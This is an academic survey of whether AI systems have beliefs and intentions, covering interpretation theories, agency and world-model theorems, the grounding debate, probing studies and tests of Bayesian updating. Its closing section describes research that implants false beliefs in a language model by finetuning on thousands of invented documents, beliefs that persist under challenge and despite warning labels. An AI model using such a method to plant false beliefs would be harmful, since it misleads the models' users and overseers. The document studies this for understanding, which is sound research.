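Every explanation of a system's behaviour must contain enough information to produce its policy, and the simplest explanations contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of a person would also have to describe her biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. Separating her real wishes from such effects takes additional information, so the realistic account will be longer.

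We also cannot use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite. We can take any reasonable explanation and reverse both parts, so that the agent has the opposite desires and always chooses as badly as possible. The reversed explanation is hardly any longer. For our controller, it would be that the controller wants to heat the room only when it is warm, but always acts against that desire. Changing the climate would not help us choose between the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every climate.

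Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but do not prove it. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was the shortest. But such a language would have the answer built in, which is close to what they recommend. They conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what is reasonable that it cannot get from behaviour.

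Interpretationists can welcome the conclusion that behaviour alone does not fix what a system believes and wants. Lewis's principle of rationalisation rules out interpreting an agent as always choosing what it considers worst. His principle of charity, which ties beliefs to evidence, rules out attributing to someone a belief that there is a minefield under the kitchen floor when they have no evidence of one. For Lewis, these principles help to define belief and desire, and are not guesses about something hidden. Someone who thinks that beliefs are hidden inner states will say that the mathematics shows only that behaviour is poor evidence for them.

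The theorems don't settle that dispute, because they assume the interpreter has only the policy. They do refute the claim that behaviour fixes beliefs and desires without help from facts about the environment or standards of reasonableness. Those standards may be unclear in places. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can affect how people judge their own values.

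### Agents as systems that would adapt

If interpretation needs responsiveness, one option is to make responsiveness part of the definition of an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

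Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse finds out, it will change its policy. It will also do so if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

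Such experiments can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenters make getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it wanted to be on the right only for the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic series of these tests correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals. They assume, among other things, that agents choose optimally after every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason.

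The definition may seem circular, because the mouse has to be aware of a change before it can adapt, and awareness seems to be a kind of belief. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse can become aware of the change over repeated trials. Experimenters can then run the test without deciding in advance what the mouse believes. But a mouse that fails to adapt might just be a slow learner, so the result may depend on how long they wait.

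The answer also depends on what we count as the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, but the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning whose weights no longer change. Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after training, because he looks at what produced the policy, while Kenton and colleagues look at what would change it. A system with fixed weights may still adapt, though, if its input contains information about the change in its environment.

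### What an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the same approach to define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent that chooses one action over another intends an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

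We can answer Davidson's question about which of several reasons a person acted on by considering what the person would have done in other circumstances. Suppose George's walk will make him fitter and let him meet Georgina. He would still go if he were sure to get fit anyway, but he would stay at home and write his essay if he were sure to meet her anyway, so his reason for going is to meet her. We can find this out without looking inside George, which Tanney should accept. But because the answer depends on what George would have done otherwise, it may be a fact about causes.

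Sometimes no single outcome is enough. Alice gives money to a charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and would have kept the money if she had stood to gain only one of these. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative as good, none of which could be left out. The charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, is not in the set.

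Intentions also depend on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues therefore give one definition of intention that uses the agent's beliefs about the world and another that uses only its behaviour. Under the behavioural definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome in the actual world.

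They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent would choose optimally after any change to the world, and would change its policy only to do better. This condition is demanding, and it excludes people like Louis, who act on false beliefs. Without it, the behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to anything that reacts when someone interferes with its surroundings.

The behavioural definition can still be useful for systems that fall short of this ideal. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained one network on levels that always had the coin at the far right, and it seemed to have learned to fetch the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another network, trained with coins in many places, stopped running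 to the end when the coin was in front of it. Both networks succeeded on the original levels, so their success there could not show which one intended to get the coin.

### What a competent agent must have learned

One can also argue in the other direction, from how a system responds to its surroundings to what it must know about them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses optimally after every change in a certain large class of changes to its environment, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects how well it does. A causal model specifies what affects what, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to work out what would happen if somebody intervened. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model is slightly inaccurate.

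Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She has to judge at once, without trial and error, which of them are most at risk. To do this well on any such ward, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

If we know that *c* = 1, we can reconstruct how reliable the responsive controller takes its sensor to be. That reliability equals the share of cold periods at which the controller starts to ignore a reading of "warm". Richens and Everitt likewise mix different changes in their proof and look for the point at which the best choice switches.

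The theorem holds for almost all environments, given four assumptions:

- The agent's choice does not alter the parts of the environment that determine how well it does.
- The best choice depends on what the environment is like.
- The person reconstructing the model knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.

The last of these is less restrictive than it seems, because coping with unannounced changes is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

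Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents whose actions do alter their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. Any state can be reached from any other, and the rules never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem concerns the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can see which actions the agent would choose for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

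√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results puts no useful limits on P.

We can apply the method to a robot facing a stiff door that sometimes opens when pushed. We let the robot choose between two goals: that the door opens at most *k* times in a hundred pushes, or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will choose the more likely goal. If it changes its choice when *k* reaches about 70, it is treating the door as one that opens about 70% of the time.

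Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For random choices, δ must be below one half. Otherwise, the theorem would have to cover a robot that tossed a coin between the two goals in the door example. That robot would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible robot, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need only be competent at a much smaller range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues work on such theorems, focusing on decisions under uncertainty.

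Richens and colleagues point out that their result completes a pattern. An agent's policy, its goal and its model of the world are related so that, under suitable assumptions, two of them determine much of the third:

| Task | What we start with | What we infer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and model | Goal |
| Extracting a world model | Policy and goal | Model |

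If we know only the policy, we have the same problem as with the lectern. We could infer both the responsive controller's goal and its trust in the sensor only because we assumed that it knew how often the room was cold.

A world model in this sense may still be much less than a set of beliefs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model of the world. The theorems show that the policy contains the information. They do not show that the system has a separate state that represents the door, or that it consults such a state when it plans. A vast list like Block's machine, with the best action for every goal and history, would contain an excellent world model. Dennett might accept such a model as evidence of belief if no practical system could achieve the same with a list,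 but Block would still want to know how the system worked.

The theorems also do not require the agent to have had any past contact with the world. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have learned its model, but their proof uses only what the agent would do. On his first day, Swampman would have the same policy as Davidson, and so would contain the same world model. That model would fit Twin Earth as well as it fits Earth, since XYZ pours, freezes and boils with the same probabilities as water. We could call it a model of water only if we also specified which planet the agent is on or came from.

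## Whether text connects a language model to the world

A language model's world model might be about water, and not XYZ, because the people who wrote its training text live among water and often write about it. If learning from their text counts as contact with water, a system could think about a world it has never sensed. Sceptics reply that learning from text puts a system in contact only with text.

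### Machines that only exchange words

In 1981, alongside his brains in vats, Putnam imagined a machine that converses well enough to pass Turing's test but has no senses or limbs. It can chat about the scenery of New England, but it couldn't recognise an apple or a steeple in front of it. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their talk of apples doesn't refer to apples, just as an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill doesn't depict him.

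The machine does have an indirect link to apples, because its designers had seen some. Putnam thought this link too weak, mainly because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist. But a prisoner who gets no news would also go on talking about apples after a blight had destroyed them all, and he would still mean apples. So someone with the right past can refer to things even if he can't respond to present changes in them. Whether a language model can refer to apples then depends on whether a past made up of text can be the right kind.

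Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text can't connect a language model to the world. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk but would fail if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult.

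In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. Because nothing in its behaviour reveals it, the sceptic has to say that its replies mean nothing, however good they are.

### Whether words need intentions behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

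Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but the object is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though another reading made more sense. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, so a speaker has to follow one set of conventions. Sita does this, consciously or not, if she has a concept of the animal and a thought containing it leads her to say "bat".

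Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything similar happens in a language model. Software turns the text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training then rewards the network for predicting tokens. They say that any beliefs or intentions it has are about tokens, and that it has no way of knowing whether the numbers stand for words or for amino acids.

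The point about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that each layer updates the numbers for a word in light of the words before it. So "bat" soon has different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket, and these can affect what the model writes next. This is the kind of inner difference that distinguishes Sita's two meanings, though it doesn't prove that the model has a concept of the animal. The point about amino acids would count equally against brains, since a neuron doesn't know what its signals stand for either.

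Other critics reject the demand for intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without any elaborate intention about what her listener will recognise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this example, because the intentions they require are much simpler. Leighton also mentions maps and diagrams, which have content because people use, correct and rely on them. Such use may be enough to give a chatbot's sentences public meanings, but it would not give the chatbot beliefs, just as it does not give a map beliefs.

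Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their argument even to logical words. Chalmers held that a symbol means "and" if a system uses it according to the right rules of inference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when two switches are on can follow the same pattern. On their view, a symbol means "and" only if the things it joins already have contents that can be true or false.

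Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), doubts that a model can learn about causes from text. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Economists think this is because droughts there lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. No one could tell from the correlation alone whether this explanation is right or prayer brings rain. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that a system can't learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions. He also holds that understanding beliefs and desires requires understanding what they cause. He concludes that a language model can't intend to change someone's beliefs, and so can't assert anything.

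But besides correlations, text contains explanations and reports of experiments, including the economists' own account of Murcia. Tiehen could reply that a model doesn't understand the word "cause" in these reports. This objection is partly testable, because Richens and Everitt proved that a system that copes well with enough different interventions must contain a causal model.

### Reference inherited from people

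Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) answer the sceptics with the kind of externalism that Putnam illustrated with elms and beeches. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's. She can refer to Peano because the name reached her from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer in the same way, since the model learns from words that people have already used to refer to things.

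Putnam could accept this for Lucy but not for his machines. Lucy's borrowed names belong to a language that she learned partly by seeing and handling other things, while a model trained only on text has borrowed all its words.

The main dispute is whether borrowing a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, held that people must intend to use a name as those they got it from do. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very slight intention is enough, such as intending to belong to a language community, and see no clear argument that models can't have it. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build the model to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp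 argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference by itself.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention to speak English would not settle whether "bat" in a sentence means the animal or the club. They raise a similar problem for Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a chatbot has learned about the name "Muhammad", then on this view it would be talking about the boxer when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the relevant information is in the conversation, which is about the customer.

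Even if a model's words inherit their reference, that wouldn't show that the model has thoughts about the same things. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who knows no French but pronounces French sentences. We can't tell whether she has beliefs from whether her sentences mean anything. Similarly, a model's sentence could be about Peano without the model believing anything about him.

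### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) asks how much meaning a model could inherit if it had no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if someone made it by accident. But language models write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy.

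Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can inherit meaning. Suppose a program copies words at random from a library. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole sentence means nothing, because its words came together by chance. Another program takes a sentence from a book and replaces one name with another. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of what it copies. Language models reliably preserve whether text is intelligible, since they produce text people can understand if they learned from such text, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

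Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to meaning at all. They imagine people whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If their text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But these people understand their own text, so its sentences are still intelligible, even though they mean something different. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in meaning despite the identical weights, as the two Oscars' words do.

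Names that models invent are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a member of the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution who was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, but the model could not have learned that name for him from its training text. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No earlier writer can have given these names their reference, because the picture did not exist until the model drew it.

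Perhaps human intentions give the new names their reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem with each:

| Whose intentions might help | Problem |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its new names would seem to refer equally well |
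| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only on the night before a rainy day, listeners could learn from it, but it would not be a word |

The new names are easy to explain if models have intentions of their own, and Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have some reason to say that they do. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this much more easily by ascribing a belief about Lu to the model than by calculating with its weights. Lederman and Mahowald count the names as some evidence for such beliefs and intentions, but they also have some sympathy for the view that the names don't refer to anything.

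The two examples involve different kinds of contact. "Marion Starlight" is connected to Robespierre only through the ordinary words around it, such as "Committee of Public Safety", and needs no link to him beyond the one those words have, whereas the picture is in the model's input. Text is the one part of the world that a text-only model encounters directly. So even people who think that thought requires contact with things have little reason to deny that such a model could think about texts.

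### Training that selects for tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière use theories like Dretske's and Millikan's to explain how a language model trained on text could represent things in the world, such as trees. On these theories, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet, since what people write depends on what the world is like. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what others have told us.

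The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. But posttraining also uses people's rankings of answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if these people always prefer the more accurate answer, the training selects inner states because they track the facts, much as learning selected the bird's state because it indicated something foul. The model can still make mistakes, as the bird did with the harmless fly.

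More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone can sometimes select such states. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation may be the most efficient way to predict the text. They expect this only in limited domains, such as games with fixed rules.

On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but its training rewarded only correct matches, so it is doubtful that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond those matches. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. The robot therefore gives the model's states no new functions, though it would if the model learned from the results.

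The account also faces a version of the Swampman case, in which someone sets a network's weights at random and they happen to match those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the network's states would initially represent nothing, though they think that even a little training would start to change this.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a fairly minor adjustment at the end of training determined whether a model had states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having such states is a separate matter from performing impressively, since simple animals have them too. This reply is fair, but if two networks work almost identically and only one has states about the world, the content of those states explains little of what that network does.

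It is also unclear what this training selects for. Judges reward answers they believe to be accurate, so if they share a misconception, training will favour states that match the misconception. The states may then have the function of tracking what judges believe, which resembles Fodor's problem about teachers. The problem is smaller when rewards depend on what happens in the world, for example when developers run the code a model writes and reward the model if the code works.

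### Goldstein and Levinstein's reply

Goldstein and Levinstein think the grounding objection relies on too simple an idea of contact with the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes the states a model enters when it processes the word "cat", so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A falling barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause it to fall, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

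A long causal chain from the world to a language model does little to show that the model's words are about the world, because causal chains connect almost everything to almost everything else. Cats cause cat hair on sofas, for example, but the hair isn't about cats. We also need a criterion for which chains matter, such as whether the system uses the information they carry or whether they involve a history of selection.

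Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a capable system could treat text as evidence. Scientists form hypotheses about particles they can't see, and an octopus might similarly work out what sort of world would produce the messages on its cable. A 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues offers some support. They trained networks on sequences produced by processes whose hidden states never appeared in the sequences. The networks' inner activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This shows that a network can learn about what produced its data. But any other process that produced the same sequences would have led to the same activity, so the activity alone doesn't determine which process it is about.

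They add that even if the objection succeeded, it would do little to support the sceptics' case, because networks of the same design can also process images. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that images make no difference unless training gives the model's states the right functions. But many AI agents are not in the octopus's position. When an agent reads a server's log, the text comes from the server itself, not from someone's description of it, and the agent's commands can affect what the server logs next.

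### What researchers have found inside models

The best-known evidence that a network can learn about more than the sequences it predicts comes from Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues studied in 2023. They trained it only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to suggest legal moves. The researchers could then use probes of its internal activity to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible first moves, and when the researchers left games starting with one of them out of the training data, the network did equally well on those games.

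A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the board. If the network's inner activity recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the position from that list. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the network doesn't use the board by changing the board inside the network, which also changed the moves it suggested. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. When they switched a piece from "yours" to "mine", the suggested moves changed to fit the new position.

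Later work suggests that the network has no single consistent method. According to Millière and Buckner, it seems to combine many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves completely determine the position, whereas a travel guide could describe a street that doesn't exist.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) probed Llama 2 models and could read off roughly where real cities and landmarks are and when events happened, which shows that the models contain this information. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that models can do well on standard tests even when their representation of a domain, such as a city's streets, is incoherent.

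In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues provided clearer evidence that a language model uses the information it stores, by tracing the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features that stood for Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using a stored fact about where Dallas is, but it could do this with just a list of cities and their states, without a map. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether language models use inner structures that mirror the real world.

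In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, which had learned only from text, knew how colours relate to each other and how directions do. They gave it a few examples that matched names for shades of red with the numbers computers use to display them, and it could then predict suitable numbers for blues. In a similar test, they gave it examples of some directions on a grid, and it could then name others, even when they rotated the grid. It must have used the relations between directions. But those relations fit a rotated compass equally well, so something else has to make one of the model's states about north and another about east.

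Text seems to convey less about bodily experience. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The ratings were most alike for features that have little to do with the senses or movement, less alike for sensory features, and least alike for features connected with moving parts of the body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

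### Which theories the evidence bears on

Externalists disagree about what connects a thinker to the world, so the same findings matter to some of them and not to others:

| What a theory requires | What the evidence contributes |
|---|---|
| Words inherited from people who used them to refer | None is needed from inside the model, because the training text supplies the history |
| States that carry information about the world | Probes support this for Othello boards, places and dates |
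| Inner structure that mirrors the world and that the system uses | There is good evidence for Othello, some for colours and directions, and less for real places |
| States that training selected because they matched the world | Alterations show which states affect the output, but not what training selected them for |
| Direct contact with things, as Davidson and Putnam required | Findings about a model's insides can't supply it |

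Even a theory that requires only that a system use the information in its states has to explain how a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner suggest studying a model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes "The key are", and a probe shows that its inner state marks the subject as plural. If changing this state to singular corrects the verb, the false state probably caused the mistake. But we can call the state false only if we already have a theory on which it is about the subject's grammatical number.

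Probing can't show whether a system has the right history either. If chance produced an exact copy of Othello-GPT, a probe would recover the board from it with the same 1.7% error, although Coelho Mollo and Millière would deny that the copy's states were about anything. To test a theory like theirs, we have to look at how the model was trained, which developers can record in far more detail than anyone could record a person's upbringing.

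Davidson could accept all of these results and still deny that the model thinks. He would require the model to have interacted with some of the things mentioned in its output, together with people who also talked about them.

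## Whether present AI systems respond to evidence and reasons

Davidson's condition for belief concerns a system's past, but we can also ask how the system responds when the world turns out to differ from what it has said. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) holds that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can "update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". On this view, this ability is part of what it is to have any beliefs, so one stubborn opinion doesn't violate the condition. A man who will never admit that his team lost fairly still has beliefs, because he changes his mind about other things, such as whether the shop is open.

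### From the bare model to the robot

Shanahan starts with the bare model, the network without any software around it. If we give it "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it will probably continue with "Burundi". He thinks the model knows at most which words tend to follow others, and that this is different from knowing where Burundi is. It also continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", where there is no fact about the world to know. He compares the model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge about Burundi but doesn't believe anything.

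A chatbot is a model plus software that manages the conversation. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether this larger system has beliefs, but he answers no for a simple chatbot. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone who knows or think again, while a simple chatbot has nothing to check its answer against.

Outside information, images or a robot body could make talk of belief more natural, but Shanahan had reservations about the systems of the time. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that ChatGPT and Claude now analyse images and video, search the web and send requests to other programs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of PaLM-E, a language model joined to a robot arm, which could pick out a bag of crisps from a counter on request.

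| Addition | Shanahan's reservation in 2022 | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | The model itself still only predicts text | Chatbots search the web, and agents act on what they find |
| Images | A model may say "dog" because it has detected a kennel, and its weights stay the same when it is wrong | Leading models accept images and video, but their weights usually stay fixed during use |
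| A body | The robot has a few simple actions and uses very little language | Language models control robots, though most people meet them only on a screen |
| Learning language by doing things with other speakers | No system had done this | Models still learn language mainly from text that people have already written |

Shanahan describes an image system that would more plausibly have beliefs. It would make guesses about a picture and check them, and an algorithm would then adjust its weights so that it stopped making false ones. Most systems don't learn this way while people are using them.

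Grace Helton's account of belief makes the fixed weights look like a serious problem. She argues that someone has a belief only if strong counter-evidence would oblige them to change it, and that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If a model can't learn after training, then on this account it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn after training, from the text in their input. For example, a model that has just read the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi is often better at giving Marie Curie's. The model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

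Goldstein and Levinstein accept that Helton's argument might still apply to the information in a model's weights, in which case that information would guide the model's answers without being a belief. But the model's answers can change, because it can rely on a news report in its input instead of older information in its weights.

### How far new evidence should move a belief

Shanahan requires a system to update its beliefs "appropriately", which needs a standard. In simple cases, Bayes' theorem supplies one. Suppose that we know nothing about how biased a coin is and treat every possible bias as equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability that the next toss will be heads is

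(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin puts the probability of heads at 0.5, and so does someone who has seen 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first person's probability rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second's to 22/43, or about 0.51. Their answers before that toss were the same, so we could not have told from them how firmly each person should hold that answer.

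In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, on coin tosses. They gave a model either a full list of tosses or only the totals, then added new tosses and used the shift in its estimate to work out how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to it. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones in either form. For the nine models, they were worth 20 to 53 as a list and 9 to 151 as totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

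The results improved greatly when a model first wrote down the number of heads and tails. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses, whichever form they were presented in. But the answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how much weight to give it.

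AI models, like people, rely on notes. If an AI agent replaces its records with a summary to save space, it may give the same answer now but respond differently to the next piece of evidence than it would have with the full records. How responsive the agent is to evidence therefore depends partly on what its software keeps in the input.

Written reasoning and tools also help with harder problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins and experiments so that models could not answer from memory, then compared the models' conclusions with those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner. They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. For example, someone who gives one team a 60% chance of winning and its only rival a 50% chance is inconsistent, and should be willing to pay £1.10 for a pair of bets that will certainly return £1. Without written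 reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' theorem. Recent reasoning models got the simpler protein problems exactly right, and when they could also run code, they came close to the right answers on problems that no formula solves.

Shanahan can't easily object that it is the code that responds to the evidence in such cases, because he ascribes beliefs to whole systems if he ascribes them at all, and the code is part of the system. A bigger worry is that a system may update well in one respect but not in another. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights and found that the larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity from evidence but did not reliably use it to predict what would happen next. The order of evidence can also affect a model's conclusions, although it should not affect a Bayesian's. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve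 Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models deciding whether to convict someone became much less likely to do so when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

### Facts that researchers implant

Davidson thought that a belief needs many connections to other beliefs. Researchers can test for such connections by giving a model a false belief and seeing how much it affects the model's other beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. For comparison, they put the claim in the prompt of a copy without this training, and directly edited the weights of another copy.

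They then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. In the baking example, a model had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The trained models usually acted on the false claim, as did the models that had it in their prompt. Directly editing the weights worked much less well.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models usually kept it. In one test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. In another, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. Thinking for longer made little difference to the trained models, which changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They were easily led to reject only claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model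 trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

The way these claims spread to related questions is good evidence that they work like beliefs. The models also kept the claims when challenged, which is harder to assess, because someone who keeps a false belief despite good arguments is being dogmatic. But the models may have had an excuse, since thousands of documents supported the claim and they had no oven in which to test it.

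A further experiment makes this excuse less convincing. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models still absorbed all but the most implausible claims, even though they could easily tell, when asked, that the documents were untrustworthy. The claims consistently failed to take hold only when the models were trained on conversations in which they were instructed to pretend that the claims were true.

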